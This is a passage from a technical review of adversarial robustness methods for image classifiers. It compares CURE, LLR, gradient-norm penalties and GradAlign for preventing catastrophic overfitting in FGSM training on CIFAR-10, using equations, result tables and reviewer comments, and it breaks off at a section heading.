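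The experiment is better evidence that curvature matters than the earlier comparison of networks before and after adversarial training, because the researchers deliberately lowered the curvature and robustness rose. They concluded that the drop in curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks. But a network can also reduce this penalty by shortening its gradients, and their bounds imply that shorter gradients also improve robustness, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

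### A stricter test of CURE

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested CURE with stronger attacks while developing a penalty of their own. They measured local linearity by the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the box:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨∇ℓ(x), δ⟩ |

For every permitted perturbation it follows that

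|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |⟨∇ℓ(x), δ⟩| + γ(ε, x)

This inequality needs no quadratic loss, only a differentiable one. It splits the possible damage into a part that depends on the gradient at the image and a part that depends on how far the loss departs from a straight line. Their local linearity regulariser, LLR, penalises both, with separate weights λ and μ:

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|⟨∇ℓ(x), δ*⟩|

Here δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. CURE compares gradients at a point chosen in advance, whereas LLR compares losses and has to search for δ* with several gradient steps. The search has to be reasonably good. In CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255 that used only the linearity term, robust accuracy was 1.6% with a one-step search and 44.5% with a two-step search.

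Both parts of the inequality helped, though controlling linearity alone accounted for most of the robust accuracy. With a ten-step search, adding the gradient term, which limits the slope, to the linearity term raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.38% to 51.13%. On ImageNet at 4/255, under a somewhat weaker attack, it rose from 41.3% to 47.0%.

To compare against CURE, Qin and colleagues used wide residual networks and an attack they called Multi-Targeted, which targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts. The published CURE network had 37.57% accuracy at 8/255, about two points lower than under a plain 20-step attack. This agrees with the original finding that CURE does not depend on masked gradients.

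They then trained a CURE network themselves for 110 epochs, replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it. This network reached 45.43%, nearly eight points more. Qin and colleagues attributed the gains of their reimplemented baselines mostly to the learning-rate schedule. The 2019 fine-tuning results thus understate what the penalty can do, and the researchers were probably at least partly right to suspect poor tuning.

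CURE still came last among the methods that Qin and colleagues trained in this way. Its accuracy under the strongest attack was 45.43%, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training and 51.13% for LLR. Adversarial training led CURE by 3.4 points under this attack but by 8.2 under the plain 20-step attack, so the weaker attack made CURE look further behind than it was. A deeper network raised CURE's accuracy only to 45.51%, while LLR gained 1.7 points.

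### The version for FGSM training

As a complete defence, original CURE compared poorly even with cheap adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set its 36.3% on ResNet-18 beside the 45.1% that their networks trained with FGSM and a random start kept under a stronger attack. They wanted the penalty for something else, to prevent FGSM training from collapsing. Their combined method, FGSM + CURE, minimises

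ℓ(x + δ) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²,  with δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed CURE's first term from the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image to the cross-entropy loss on the FGSM image. In the penalty, they replaced the step hz with the full FGSM step δ. Both steps point in the same direction, so only the step length changes. They also applied the penalty throughout training from scratch instead of fine-tuning a trained network.

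With these changes, the penalty has a narrower role than in original CURE, where it had to provide all the robustness. Training on FGSM images now lowers the loss at the point where the linear approximation predicts it will be highest, and the penalty helps keep that prediction accurate. In Qin and colleagues' inequality, the FGSM loss mainly limits the part due to the slope, while CURE mainly limits the part due to nonlinearity.

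How well the penalty does this can be seen by writing the error of the linear approximation at the FGSM image exactly:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨∇ℓ(x), δ⟩ = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇ℓ(x + sδ) − ∇ℓ(x), δ⟩ ds

The variable s runs from 0 at the original image to 1 at the FGSM image. The error depends on the change of gradient at every point in between, and the penalty measures it only at the end. For a quadratic loss that is sufficient, because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the step. The error is then exactly half of ⟨∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x), δ⟩, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most

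½ · ε√d · ‖∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂

The penalty could miss nonlinearity in a real network, since it would be zero if the gradient changed partway along the step and then returned to its original value. But it is large when the loss rises steeply at first and is falling by the end of the step, because the gradient there points the other way. One would expect a loss of this shape after catastrophic overfitting, when short perturbations along the FGSM direction do more harm than long ones.

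FGSM training already computes the gradient with respect to the pixels at x and runs the network on x + δ. The penalty also requires computing this gradient at x + δ and using double backpropagation through both gradients. As with the gradient-norm penalty, double backpropagation treats δ as a constant.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested whether it matters that CURE takes its second gradient at the FGSM point. When they used CURE with the loss on unaltered images, the FGSM point had an advantage, in line with the original reasoning about high-curvature directions. With the loss on FGSM images, they tested GradAlign, which normally takes its second gradient at a random point. Moving that point to the end of the FGSM step made no substantial difference. The choice of direction therefore seems to matter more when the penalty has to create robustness by itself than when it only has to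 stabilise FGSM training, though the second test used GradAlign rather than CURE.

### How much longer is the new step?

How the original step compares with an FGSM step depends on the units of the original experiment. The vector z has unit length and 3,072 entries of equal size, so each entry is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. With h = 1.5, the step changes every pixel by 0.027. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their pixel values lie between 0 and 255. Taken literally, this means the step is 0.027 of one brightness level, about 300 times shorter than an FGSM step of eight levels. If the network received pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, the step is 6.9/255, slightly shorter than the FGSM step of 8/255.

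The second reading is more plausible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite step to capture changes over the neighbourhood that matters for attacks, and a step of 0.027 levels would cover almost none of it. The size of their eigenvalues also supports this reading. They plotted the curvature of the original CIFAR-10 network on an axis that runs up to 4. Moving a distance of 1 along a direction with curvature 4 adds ½ · 4 · 1² = 2 to the loss, even without any contribution from the slope, and a loss of 0.69 is enough to change the answer in a two-class problem. On the scale from 0 to 255, that distance is a typical change of 0.018 levels per pixel, far below the rounding error of an ordinary image file. On the scale from 0 to 1, it is a typical change of 4.6/255, a size at which undefended networks do fail.

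This evidence is indirect, and the paper does not specify how the code scaled the images before they entered the network, so the question remains unresolved. If the code also divided the pixels by their standard deviation, as is common, the step would have yet another length.

On the more plausible reading, the full FGSM step at 8/255 is only 16% longer than the original step, and the important change in 2020 was to put FGSM images into the loss. At 16/255 the full FGSM step is about 2.3 times as long as the original, so the penalty compares gradients over a distance that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had not used.

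## What happened when each penalty was added to FGSM training?

In an appendix, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report adding either the gradient-norm penalty or CURE to FGSM training at radii of 8/255 and 16/255. Both penalties prevented catastrophic overfitting at 8/255. At 16/255, CURE prevented it in every run, while the gradient-norm penalty's results varied widely between runs. Their own penalty, GradAlign, did about as well as CURE at 8/255 and gave more robust networks at 16/255.

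### GradAlign

GradAlign turns gradient alignment, the average cosine that fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch-23 collapse, into a penalty. FGSM + GradAlign minimises the average of

ℓ(x + δ) + λ( 1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) )

where δ is the full FGSM step and x + η is a random point of the box around the image. The penalty is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Like CURE, it compares gradients at two points. But it draws the second point at random, and it ignores the lengths of both gradients. Doubling every gradient would quadruple the gradient-norm and CURE penalties and leave GradAlign unchanged.

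GradAlign ignores the gradient's length, so it doesn't penalise some curvature that CURE does. Suppose the loss is an increasing function φ(s) of a linear score s = ⟨w, x⟩, where x is the image. Its gradient is φ′(s)w, which can vary in length but not in direction. The FGSM step raises s as far as the box allows, so it finds the worst perturbation however strongly φ curves. GradAlign is zero for this loss, while CURE is positive whenever the slope of φ differs between the two ends of the step. One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper found it sensible that FGSM needs only aligned gradients, not a linear loss.

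### The comparison

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with a learning rate that rose to 0.3 and then fell. They ran each method with five random seeds, used the same radius for training and testing, and chose each penalty's weight by grid search. They did not stop any run early, so a collapse at any point would show in the final figures unless the network recovered.

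They measured clean accuracy on all 10,000 test images and robust accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen images, using PGD-50-10 with a step size of ε/4. They trained in half precision to save time but ran the attacks in single precision, because rounding errors in the gradient can make a network look more robust than it is. This matters most for a penalty that shrinks gradients, since entries that round to zero disable the attack.

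The table gives their results as averages over the five seeds, with standard deviations. The two PGD rows show results for multi-step adversarial training without a penalty.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 ± 1.3% | 0.02 ± 0.04% | 73.76 ± 7.4% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32 ± 0.08% | 45.10 ± 0.56% | 72.18 ± 3.7% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
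| FGSM + gradient-norm penalty | 77.47 ± 0.14% | 46.69 ± 1.27% | 56.44 ± 2.22% | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
| FGSM + CURE | 80.20 ± 0.29% | 47.25 ± 0.21% | 62.39 ± 0.42% | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00 ± 0.37% | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 58.46 ± 0.22% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15 ± 0.48% | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 68.65 ± 5.83% | 9.92 ± 14.00% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88 ± 0.37% | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 60.28 ± 0.50% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |

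### At 8/255 both penalties work

Adding any one of the three penalties to FGSM training raised final robust accuracy from almost zero to about 47%. The standard deviations show that no run collapsed. With five runs, none can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so every run with the gradient-norm penalty kept at least 44% and every run with CURE kept at least 46%.

The penalties differed more in clean accuracy than in robust accuracy. Networks trained with the gradient-norm penalty averaged 77.47% clean accuracy, 2.7 points below CURE and 3.5 below GradAlign, with no gain in robust accuracy. Some loss of clean accuracy is expected because a penalty on gradient size discourages any steep response to the image, including responses that help distinguish the classes.

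Plain FGSM is a weak baseline at this radius, because a random start already prevents the collapse with almost no extra computation. Compared with FGSM with a random start, CURE raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points. The gradient-norm penalty raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 6.9. Two-step PGD training did better than all three penalised methods on both measures. It needs three backward passes per image instead of the two in FGSM training, so it takes about 50% more computation, while GradAlign made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. The experiment shows that the penalties can prevent the collapse at 8/255, but it gives little practical reason to use them there.

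Adding FGSM images to CURE training improves robustness. FGSM + CURE has almost the same clean accuracy as the original CURE ResNet-18, but its robust accuracy is 11 points higher, even though it was tested against a stronger attack. Part of the gain probably comes from other changes in training, since Qin and colleagues also made CURE alone much more robust with a longer schedule.

One reviewer argued that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had given too little credit to CURE and LLR, which are competitive without adversarial training. LLR with a two-step search had reached 46.47% accuracy under an ordinary untargeted attack, about one percentage point less than FGSM + GradAlign. The comparison somewhat favors LLR, because its result came from a much wider network, and wider networks are usually more robust.

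### At 16/255 they part ways

When the radius was doubled, every low-compute method without a penalty failed in at least some runs. Plain FGSM and FGSM with a random start both ended at 0% in all five runs, and two-step PGD training collapsed in some.

CURE averaged 25.38% with a deviation of 0.29, which puts every run between 24.8% and 26.0%. By the same reasoning, every GradAlign run lies between 27.5% and 30.3%, so the worst GradAlign run was more robust than the best CURE run. The results in the paper's appendix show that FGSM + CURE also works at 16/255 without early stopping. Andriushchenko and Flammarion write elsewhere in the paper that only FGSM + GradAlign does, but they are referring to the one-step methods in their main comparison, which did not include FGSM + CURE.

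CURE's lower robust accuracy came with higher clean accuracy. Against GradAlign it gave up 3.5 points of robust accuracy and gained 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Which network makes fewer mistakes therefore depends on how often it is attacked. If a fraction q of the images carries a PGD perturbation and the rest are unaltered, the two networks are equally accurate when

3.93(1 − q) = 3.50q

which gives q ≈ 0.53. CURE would make fewer mistakes if less than about half of the images were attacked, and GradAlign if more were. For a security application that assumes the worst about every input, GradAlign is the better of the two. Ten-step PGD training was better still, with 7.9 points more robust accuracy than CURE for 2.1 points less clean accuracy, though it takes more than five times as many backward passes as plain FGSM.

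The gradient-norm penalty had the lowest clean accuracy of any method in the table at this radius, and its robust accuracy of 13.64 ± 11.2% is hard to interpret as an average.

### What a deviation of 11.2 points can mean

A standard deviation almost as large as the mean suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not publish the result of each seed, so any account of the individual runs is a reconstruction. The simplest one has three runs ending at 22.7% and two at 0%. Their mean is 13.6%, and their standard deviation is

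√( ( 3 · (22.7 − 13.6)² + 2 · (0 − 13.6)² ) / 5 ) ≈ 11.1

which is very close to the published figure. The calculation divides by the number of runs. The other common formula, for estimating the deviation from a sample, divides by one less and gives about 12.5. If the published deviation comes from that second formula, two runs at exactly 0% are impossible, and the weak runs must have kept at least some robustness.

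Other combinations also fit, such as runs at 0%, 2%, 14%, 25% and 27%, which have a mean of 13.6% and, by the first formula, a deviation of 11.2. In the first reconstruction, even a successful run with the gradient-norm penalty is less robust than every run with CURE, but in this one the best run is more robust than all of them. The published figures therefore don't show whether the penalty is only unreliable at 16/255 or also weaker when it works.

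With this mean and deviation, at least one run must have ended above 20% and at least one below 9%. The worst run therefore did worse under attack than a network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label, which would score 10%. Plain FGSM training had no run above zero, so the penalty did help, but not every time.

When plain FGSM training collapses, the network usually gains clean accuracy as it loses robustness, and at 16/255 its final clean accuracy averaged 73.76%. Every run with the gradient-norm penalty ended between 52% and 61%, so the runs that lost robustness gained little or no clean accuracy. Perhaps the penalty still restricted these networks after it no longer kept them robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't report FGSM accuracy for these runs, so it isn't certain that they failed in the same way as plain FGSM training. They wrote only that the penalty led to unstable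 final performance.

### GradAlign with its parts changed

They also tried two variants of GradAlign to see which of its features mattered. One took the second gradient at the FGSM point instead of a random point, which made no substantial difference. GradAlign and CURE differ both in where they take the second gradient and in how they compare the two gradients. If the location hardly matters, the method of comparison is the more likely source of the gap at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected that GradAlign does better because it depends only on the directions of the gradients.

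One reviewer wondered whether random sampling, which replaces LLR's search for the worst point, would still find enough nonlinearity in images with many more pixels. In the variant's results on CIFAR-10, a random point worked as well as one in a direction of high curvature, but this doesn't settle the question for larger images.

In the other variant, they applied GradAlign to a network trained on unaltered images, and its robustness did not improve significantly. GradAlign's definition suggests this result, since a network whose loss is steep but perfectly linear has a penalty of zero and is easy to attack. The gradient-norm penalty and CURE, by contrast, both produce some robustness when used alone. GradAlign can make FGSM training work, but the robustness has to come from training on the FGSM images.

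Neither variant comes with published accuracies, so "no substantial difference" and "not significantly" are the researchers' own judgements.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The deviations in the table measure only how much the results vary between seeds. Robust accuracy also depends on which 1,000 images happened to be chosen. For an accuracy of 47%, the standard error from this choice is

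√( 0.47 · 0.53 / 1000 ) ≈ 1.6 points

Andriushchenko and Flammarion almost certainly tested all five networks on the same images. Drawing fresh images for each seed would by itself have produced a deviation of about 1.6 points between seeds, but the deviations for CURE and GradAlign at 8/255 are only 0.21 and 0.24. Averaging over seeds therefore does not remove the error that comes from the choice of images.

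At 8/255, CURE and GradAlign differ by 0.33 points, or about three images in a thousand. The paper gives two averages for ten-step PGD training at this radius, 50.48% and 50.04%, which differ by more than that. The order of the three penalties in robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore means very little. At 16/255, the gap between CURE and GradAlign is 3.5 points. The standard error of this difference would be about 2.0 points if the two methods had been tested on separate sets of images. It is smaller because they were tested on the same images, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The gap is therefore probably real, and the differences in clean accuracy, which were measured on ten times as many images, certainly are.

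Five seeds are enough to expose frequent failures but can miss occasional ones. A method that collapses in one run out of five would get through five runs without a collapse about a third of the time. CURE's narrow spread is encouraging, though it comes from only five runs. A method close to failure would probably have some weaker runs first, as the gradient-norm penalty may have done at 8/255, where its deviation was five to six times those of the others.

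The training schedule may also have made catastrophic overfitting easier to avoid. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that a learning rate that rises and then falls can act as implicit early stopping, because the network changes little near the end of the run. They trained FGSM + GradAlign at 8/255 for up to 200 epochs and saw no catastrophic overfitting. They report no such long runs for CURE or the gradient-norm penalty, and no results for either beyond 16/255. GradAlign did not collapse even at 32/255, but its clean accuracy there was only 23.07%, too low for practical use.

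All results for the two older penalties come from one architecture and one dataset. One reviewer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper objected that its evidence came mainly from CIFAR-10, and their response did not change the reviewer's mind. The GradAlign results partly support this objection. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, FGSM + GradAlign reached 42.08% at 8/255, while two-step PGD training reached 47.28%. On CIFAR-10 the same gap was less than a point. At 12/255 on SVHN the order reversed, with 24.04% for GradAlign and an unstable 14.30 ± 13.34% for two-step PGD. If GradAlign's standing changes this much between two sets of small images, CURE's may too. Testing on ImageNet would have helped little at the radii Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried, because plain FGSM training did not collapse there and a penalty would have had nothing to prevent.

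### Computation and early stopping

Two reviewers doubted whether penalties that need double backpropagation belong in fast training. One pointed out that a method three times as slow as FGSM training should be compared with three-step PGD. Counting backward passes would call for an even stronger baseline, because three times as many as FGSM training needs are enough for five-step PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested PGD training with only two and ten steps. They later reported that GradAlign slowed training by a factor of two to three, depending on the dataset, batch size and GPU utilization. They published no timings for FGSM + CURE, which should take about as long as GradAlign, or for the gradient-norm penalty, which should be faster because it involves only one input gradient.

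The other reviewer suspected that the combined method could be slower than multi-step PGD and would have preferred early stopping because it is simple and efficient. At 16/255, CURE is only about three points more robust than FGSM with a random start and early stopping, a modest gain for much more computation. Early stopping also rescued two-step PGD training, whose robust accuracy then came close to GradAlign's at most radii and fell slightly behind only near 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion replied to the general argument for early stopping by saying that it often sacrifices much of the clean accuracy. FGSM + GradAlign ended with about the same clean accuracy as ten-step PGD training, and at 16/255 the clean accuracy of FGSM + CURE was two points higher than that of ten-step PGD.

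### The missing test with stronger attacks

A reviewer also asked for results under AutoAttack or a similar attack in case the gradients were misleading, though the reviewer thought this unlikely. The published paper by Andriushchenko and Flammarion reports these results for GradAlign. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of FGSM + GradAlign from 47.58% to 44.54%, and that of FGSM with a random start from 45.10% to 42.80%. Drops of two to three points are normal at this radius for defences whose gradients are not misleading. At 16/255, the accuracy of FGSM + GradAlign fell much further, from 28.88% to 20.56%.

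They did not run AutoAttack on the networks trained with CURE or the gradient-norm penalty, although it matters more for these networks because a network can lower either penalty, but not GradAlign, just by shortening its gradients. Earlier checks on CURE found no sign of gradient masking, but those networks were trained without FGSM images and, on CIFAR-10, tested at 8/255. At 16/255, GradAlign lost 8.3 points under AutoAttack, more than twice its lead over CURE under PGD, so CURE could be close behind GradAlign or much weaker.

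## Why did the gradient-norm penalty fail at the large radius when CURE did not?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign does better than CURE and the gradient-norm penalty at 16/255 because it compares only the directions of gradients and ignores their length. That could explain why GradAlign gave more robust networks than CURE, but it can't explain why CURE trained stably while the gradient-norm penalty's results varied from run to run, because both penalties depend on gradient length.

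A more likely reason is that CURE measures how the gradient changes over the FGSM step, while the gradient-norm penalty measures only the gradient at the image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion published only accuracies for the unstable runs, not gradient or curvature measurements, so support for this explanation has to come from the algebra of the penalties and from experiments with other training methods.

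### Length and direction

Write g for the input gradient at the image, g′ for the input gradient at the FGSM image, and cos for the cosine of the angle between them. Expanding the square in CURE gives

‖g′ − g‖² = ‖g′‖² + ‖g‖² − 2‖g‖‖g′‖ cos

Adding and subtracting 2‖g‖‖g′‖ turns this into

‖g′ − g‖² = (‖g′‖ − ‖g‖)² + 2‖g‖‖g′‖(1 − cos)

The first term measures the change in the gradient's length, and the second measures the change in its direction, weighted by both lengths. GradAlign penalises only 1 − cos, normally with the second gradient taken at a random point. The gradient-norm penalty is ‖g‖², which does not depend on g′.

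A two-pixel image is enough to show the difference. Let g = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The table gives each penalty before weighting, with GradAlign evaluated at the same second point as CURE.

| Gradient at the FGSM image | Gradient norm | CURE | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4), unchanged | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), twice as long | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.4, −0.3), turned by a right angle | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
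| As in the row above, with both gradients divided by 10 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 1 |

The gradient-norm penalty is the same in the first three rows, although one-step training would work much better in some than in others. In the first two, the FGSM direction is still correct at the end of the step. In the third, FGSM raises both pixels, but by the end of the step, lowering the second pixel would increase the loss. CURE and GradAlign both penalise this change in the gradient.

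Dividing both gradients by ten cuts the gradient-norm and CURE penalties by a factor of a hundred but leaves the step just as misleading. A network can therefore lower either penalty without becoming any more suitable for one-step training. GradAlign rules this out, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion intended.

One of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments comes close to testing their explanation. Dividing both gradients by their lengths removes the first term of the decomposition and turns CURE into 2(1 − cos). Apart from the factor of two, this is the GradAlign variant that takes its second gradient at the FGSM point. They found that this variant performed much like ordinary GradAlign, but they don't say which radius they used. If the result also holds at 16/255, then removing the lengths raises CURE to GradAlign's level, and their explanation of the gap between the two is right.

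### Slope against curvature

For the gap between CURE and the gradient-norm penalty, the question is what each penalty does to the accuracy of the FGSM step. A useful formula comes from Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, a one-step training method that adjusts the length of its steps to the curvature of the loss. Let p be the vector of gradient signs, so that FGSM moves the image by εp. If the loss is quadratic, a step of size α along p changes it by

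α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where H is again the input Hessian. If the loss curves upwards along p, the longest permitted step does the most damage. If it curves downwards, pᵀHp is negative and the loss peaks at

α* = ‖g‖₁ / |pᵀHp|

A step longer than α* overshoots the loss peak, and one longer than 2α* produces a supposedly adversarial image with a lower loss than the original. Teymourian and colleagues note that such images become more frequent when catastrophic overfitting sets in.

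The full FGSM step is therefore right only if ε is at most α*, the ratio of slope to downward curvature. Going from 8/255 to 16/255 doubles the ratio required. CURE helps by lowering the curvature. The gradient-norm penalty lowers the slope, which reduces the ratio unless the curvature falls at least proportionally.

The table shows how much this can matter, starting from a slope of 1 and a downward curvature of 20 and halving one at a time.

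| Slope ‖g‖₁ | Downward curvature | Best step α* | Rise in loss after a full step of 8/255 | Rise after a full step of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.006 | −0.008 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.043 |

With half the slope, the full step at 8/255 overshoots slightly but still finds nearly the worst point. At 16/255, the full step produces a training image with a lower loss than the original, while an attacker who stops at 0.025 still raises the loss. With half the curvature, the full step raises the loss the most at both radii.

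This matches the 2020 results, but it is an inference that depends on the gradient-norm penalty lowering the slope more than the curvature. If the penalty only scaled the loss down, both would fall by the same factor and α* would stay the same. In the actual runs, the penalty must also have changed the curvature in a useful way, because some of the networks trained with it stayed robust at 16/255.

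The direction of the gradient follows a similar rule. Teymourian and colleagues prove that for a short step δ

1 − cos ≈ ‖(Hδ)⊥‖² / (2‖g‖²)

where (Hδ)⊥ is the part of the gradient's change that lies at right angles to g. An FGSM step has the same length however short the gradient is, so halving the gradient without changing the curvature quadruples the misalignment. CURE is approximately ‖Hδ‖² for a short step, which contains the same perpendicular part without dividing it by the gradient's length. The lemma assumes a smooth loss and a small step, so for a ReLU network at 16/255 it is only a rough guide.

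The timing of the collapse also favours CURE. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the attack step, both of which one-step training already computes. This is almost the same cosine as in the decomposition of CURE. In a run of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. Unless the gradients shrank at the same time, a CURE penalty would have started to rise before the robustness was gone. By contrast, the gradient norm in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run rose too late for a penalty on it to prevent the collapse.

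### A gradient that is short only at the image

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse in a small network to a single noise-amplifying filter, which is an example of what a penalty at the image can miss. On unaltered images, the filter's outputs were mostly negative, so most of its ReLU units were off and contributed nothing to the input gradient. Adding a little random noise switched nearly half of them on.

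For a network with one such filter, Andriushchenko and Flammarion give the cosine between the two gradients as an explicit formula. If all the units have equally strong outgoing connections, it reduces to

cos = n_both / √(n_clean · n_noisy)

which counts the units that are on at the clean image, at the noisy image and at both. Suppose that 1 unit in 100 is on for the clean image, and 50 are on for the noisy one, including the first. The cosine is then 1/√50, or about 0.14. That is close to the values of 0.08 and 0.12 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion report for their four-filter network after its collapse.

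The squared length of the gradient is proportional to the number of units that are on. If one unit contributes 1, the gradient-norm penalty is 1, while the squared difference between the gradients is 49. The filter and its outgoing weights also grew much larger after the collapse, while the other filters and their outgoing weights did not. That growth would raise both penalties by the same factor, but the gradient-norm penalty starts from a value 49 times smaller.

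The example fits GradAlign better than CURE, because GradAlign takes its second gradient at a randomly perturbed image and CURE takes it at the FGSM image. If the network had only this filter, FGSM would not change any patch where the filter's unit is off, since the gradient there is zero. In the real network, the other three filters supply a gradient in those patches, so the FGSM step probably switches on some of this filter's units, but how many is unknown.

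### A loss shape that CURE misses

CURE looks further than the gradient-norm penalty, but only to one other point. Let s run from 0 at the image to 1 at the FGSM image, and suppose that the loss along the step is

ℓ(s) = ℓ(0) + 0.2s + sin²(πs)

The slope of the loss along the FGSM step is 0.2 + π sin(2πs), which is 0.2 at both ends, so CURE measures no change between them. Yet the loss rises by only 0.2 at the FGSM image and by 1.1 halfway there, so the network trains on a nearly harmless image rather than on the much more harmful one at half the perturbation size. The gradient-norm penalty is also small, because the slope at the FGSM image is only 0.2, while the maximum is about 3.3.

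For an image with 3,072 pixel values, GradAlign's random point in the box typically lies only about 1% of the way along the FGSM step, forwards or backwards, because its many small random shifts mostly cancel in any given direction. GradAlign therefore barely measures a hump that exists only along the FGSM step. It works better when the loss is strongly curved in most directions at once, as it is during a collapse, according to Teymourian and colleagues. In healthy training, the gradient aligns better with the gradient at a nearby point in a random direction than with one in the adversarial direction, but this difference disappears in the collapse.

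Collapsed networks do have humps of this kind, as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run showed. Teymourian and colleagues took a network that had undergone catastrophic overfitting at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes, including negative ones that move the image against the gradient. Its accuracy was high for steps of 6/255 and −2/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training with a large, fixed-length step.

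This is a particular concern for CURE, which takes its second gradient at exactly the points used as training examples. CURE would probably still penalize the hump that Teymourian and colleagues found, because the loss no longer rises steeply by the end of the step. The penalty would miss a hump only if the slope at the end of the step returned to its original value for every pixel. CURE's results at 16/255 show no sign of this. PGD-50-10 moves in steps of a quarter of the radius and would have found such humps if they were common.

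If a fixed step length causes the problem, varying it should help, and Teymourian and colleagues argue that this is why random starts work. They point to N-FGSM, which adds larger random noise than usual and does not clip the result back into the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had explained random starts by the shorter perturbations they produce, but N-FGSM's perturbations are longer and it still prevents the collapse at radii where FGSM with a random start does not. Length alone therefore can't explain why random starts work. But variety seems to matter less than the choice of step length. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the random variation from SORA, its accuracy under PGD on a set of medical images hardly changed (45.4% against 45.6%), and when they removed the adjustment to curvature it fell to 17.2%. This again suggests that curvature is what matters, which favours CURE over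 a penalty on the gradient norm.

### Does curvature rise before the collapse?

High curvature after a collapse could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, addressed this by provoking the collapse deliberately. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, a different one for each class, and varied its strength β, which is how much it changed each pixel. They then trained an 18-layer residual network on the altered images with FGSM.

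At radii of 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images did not collapse. It also succeeded with patterns much weaker than the radius, which the network did not use, and with much stronger ones, which were enough for robust classification on their own. Training collapsed when the pattern's strength β was about equal to the radius ε. At that strength, the pattern perfectly identifies the class of an unattacked image, but an attacker can largely erase it, so a robust network has to combine it with the photograph's harder-to-learn features.

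Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked the curvature during one such experiment, with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. They measured it as the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. Under both FGSM and PGD training, it rose steeply before epoch 8. It then levelled off with PGD, but with FGSM it shot up at epoch 8, when the collapse came, and ended 100 times higher. The curvature went through the same two phases in training on the original CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

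They also altered the photographs to remove any component shared with the patterns. A network could then classify the images without combining the two kinds of feature. Curvature stayed low throughout, and none of the earlier combinations of β and ε led to a collapse.

They argue that the network becomes more curved because combining easy features with hard ones requires nonlinearity. Once the curvature is high enough to make FGSM fail, the training examples no longer force the network to be robust, and it can rely on the easy features alone. Consistent with this, accuracy on images without the patterns fell after the collapse, as it would if the network had stopped using what it had learned from the photographs.

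This is the best evidence that a penalty should control curvature. The rise in curvature came before the collapse, also occurred in PGD training, and disappeared when the researchers removed its supposed cause. They also found that stronger settings of GradAlign and N-FGSM lowered the curvature and prevented the collapse. However, they changed the data and the training method rather than the curvature itself, so something else that changed with it could be responsible for the collapse.

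If they are right, CURE directly penalizes the curvature that grows out of control, while the gradient-norm penalty affects it only indirectly. But robust networks seem to need some curvature, since it also rises in PGD training, so a CURE penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse at 16/255 might also hold back useful learning. That might partly explain why CURE's networks were less robust than GradAlign's at that radius, though it doesn't explain why they were more accurate on clean images.

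Like the gradient-norm penalty, removing fine detail from the training images works at 8/255 and fails at 16/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues blurred the CIFAR-10 images with a filter and trained on them with FGSM. At 8/255 this prevented the collapse and gave 47.0% robust accuracy, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same images. At 16/255 robust accuracy was 0%. They suspect that the features that trigger the collapse at the larger radius are more varied than fine detail alone. Any partial remedy may therefore stop working as the radius grows, and the gradient-norm penalty's failure need not have a cause specific to that penalty.

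### Is local linearity necessary?

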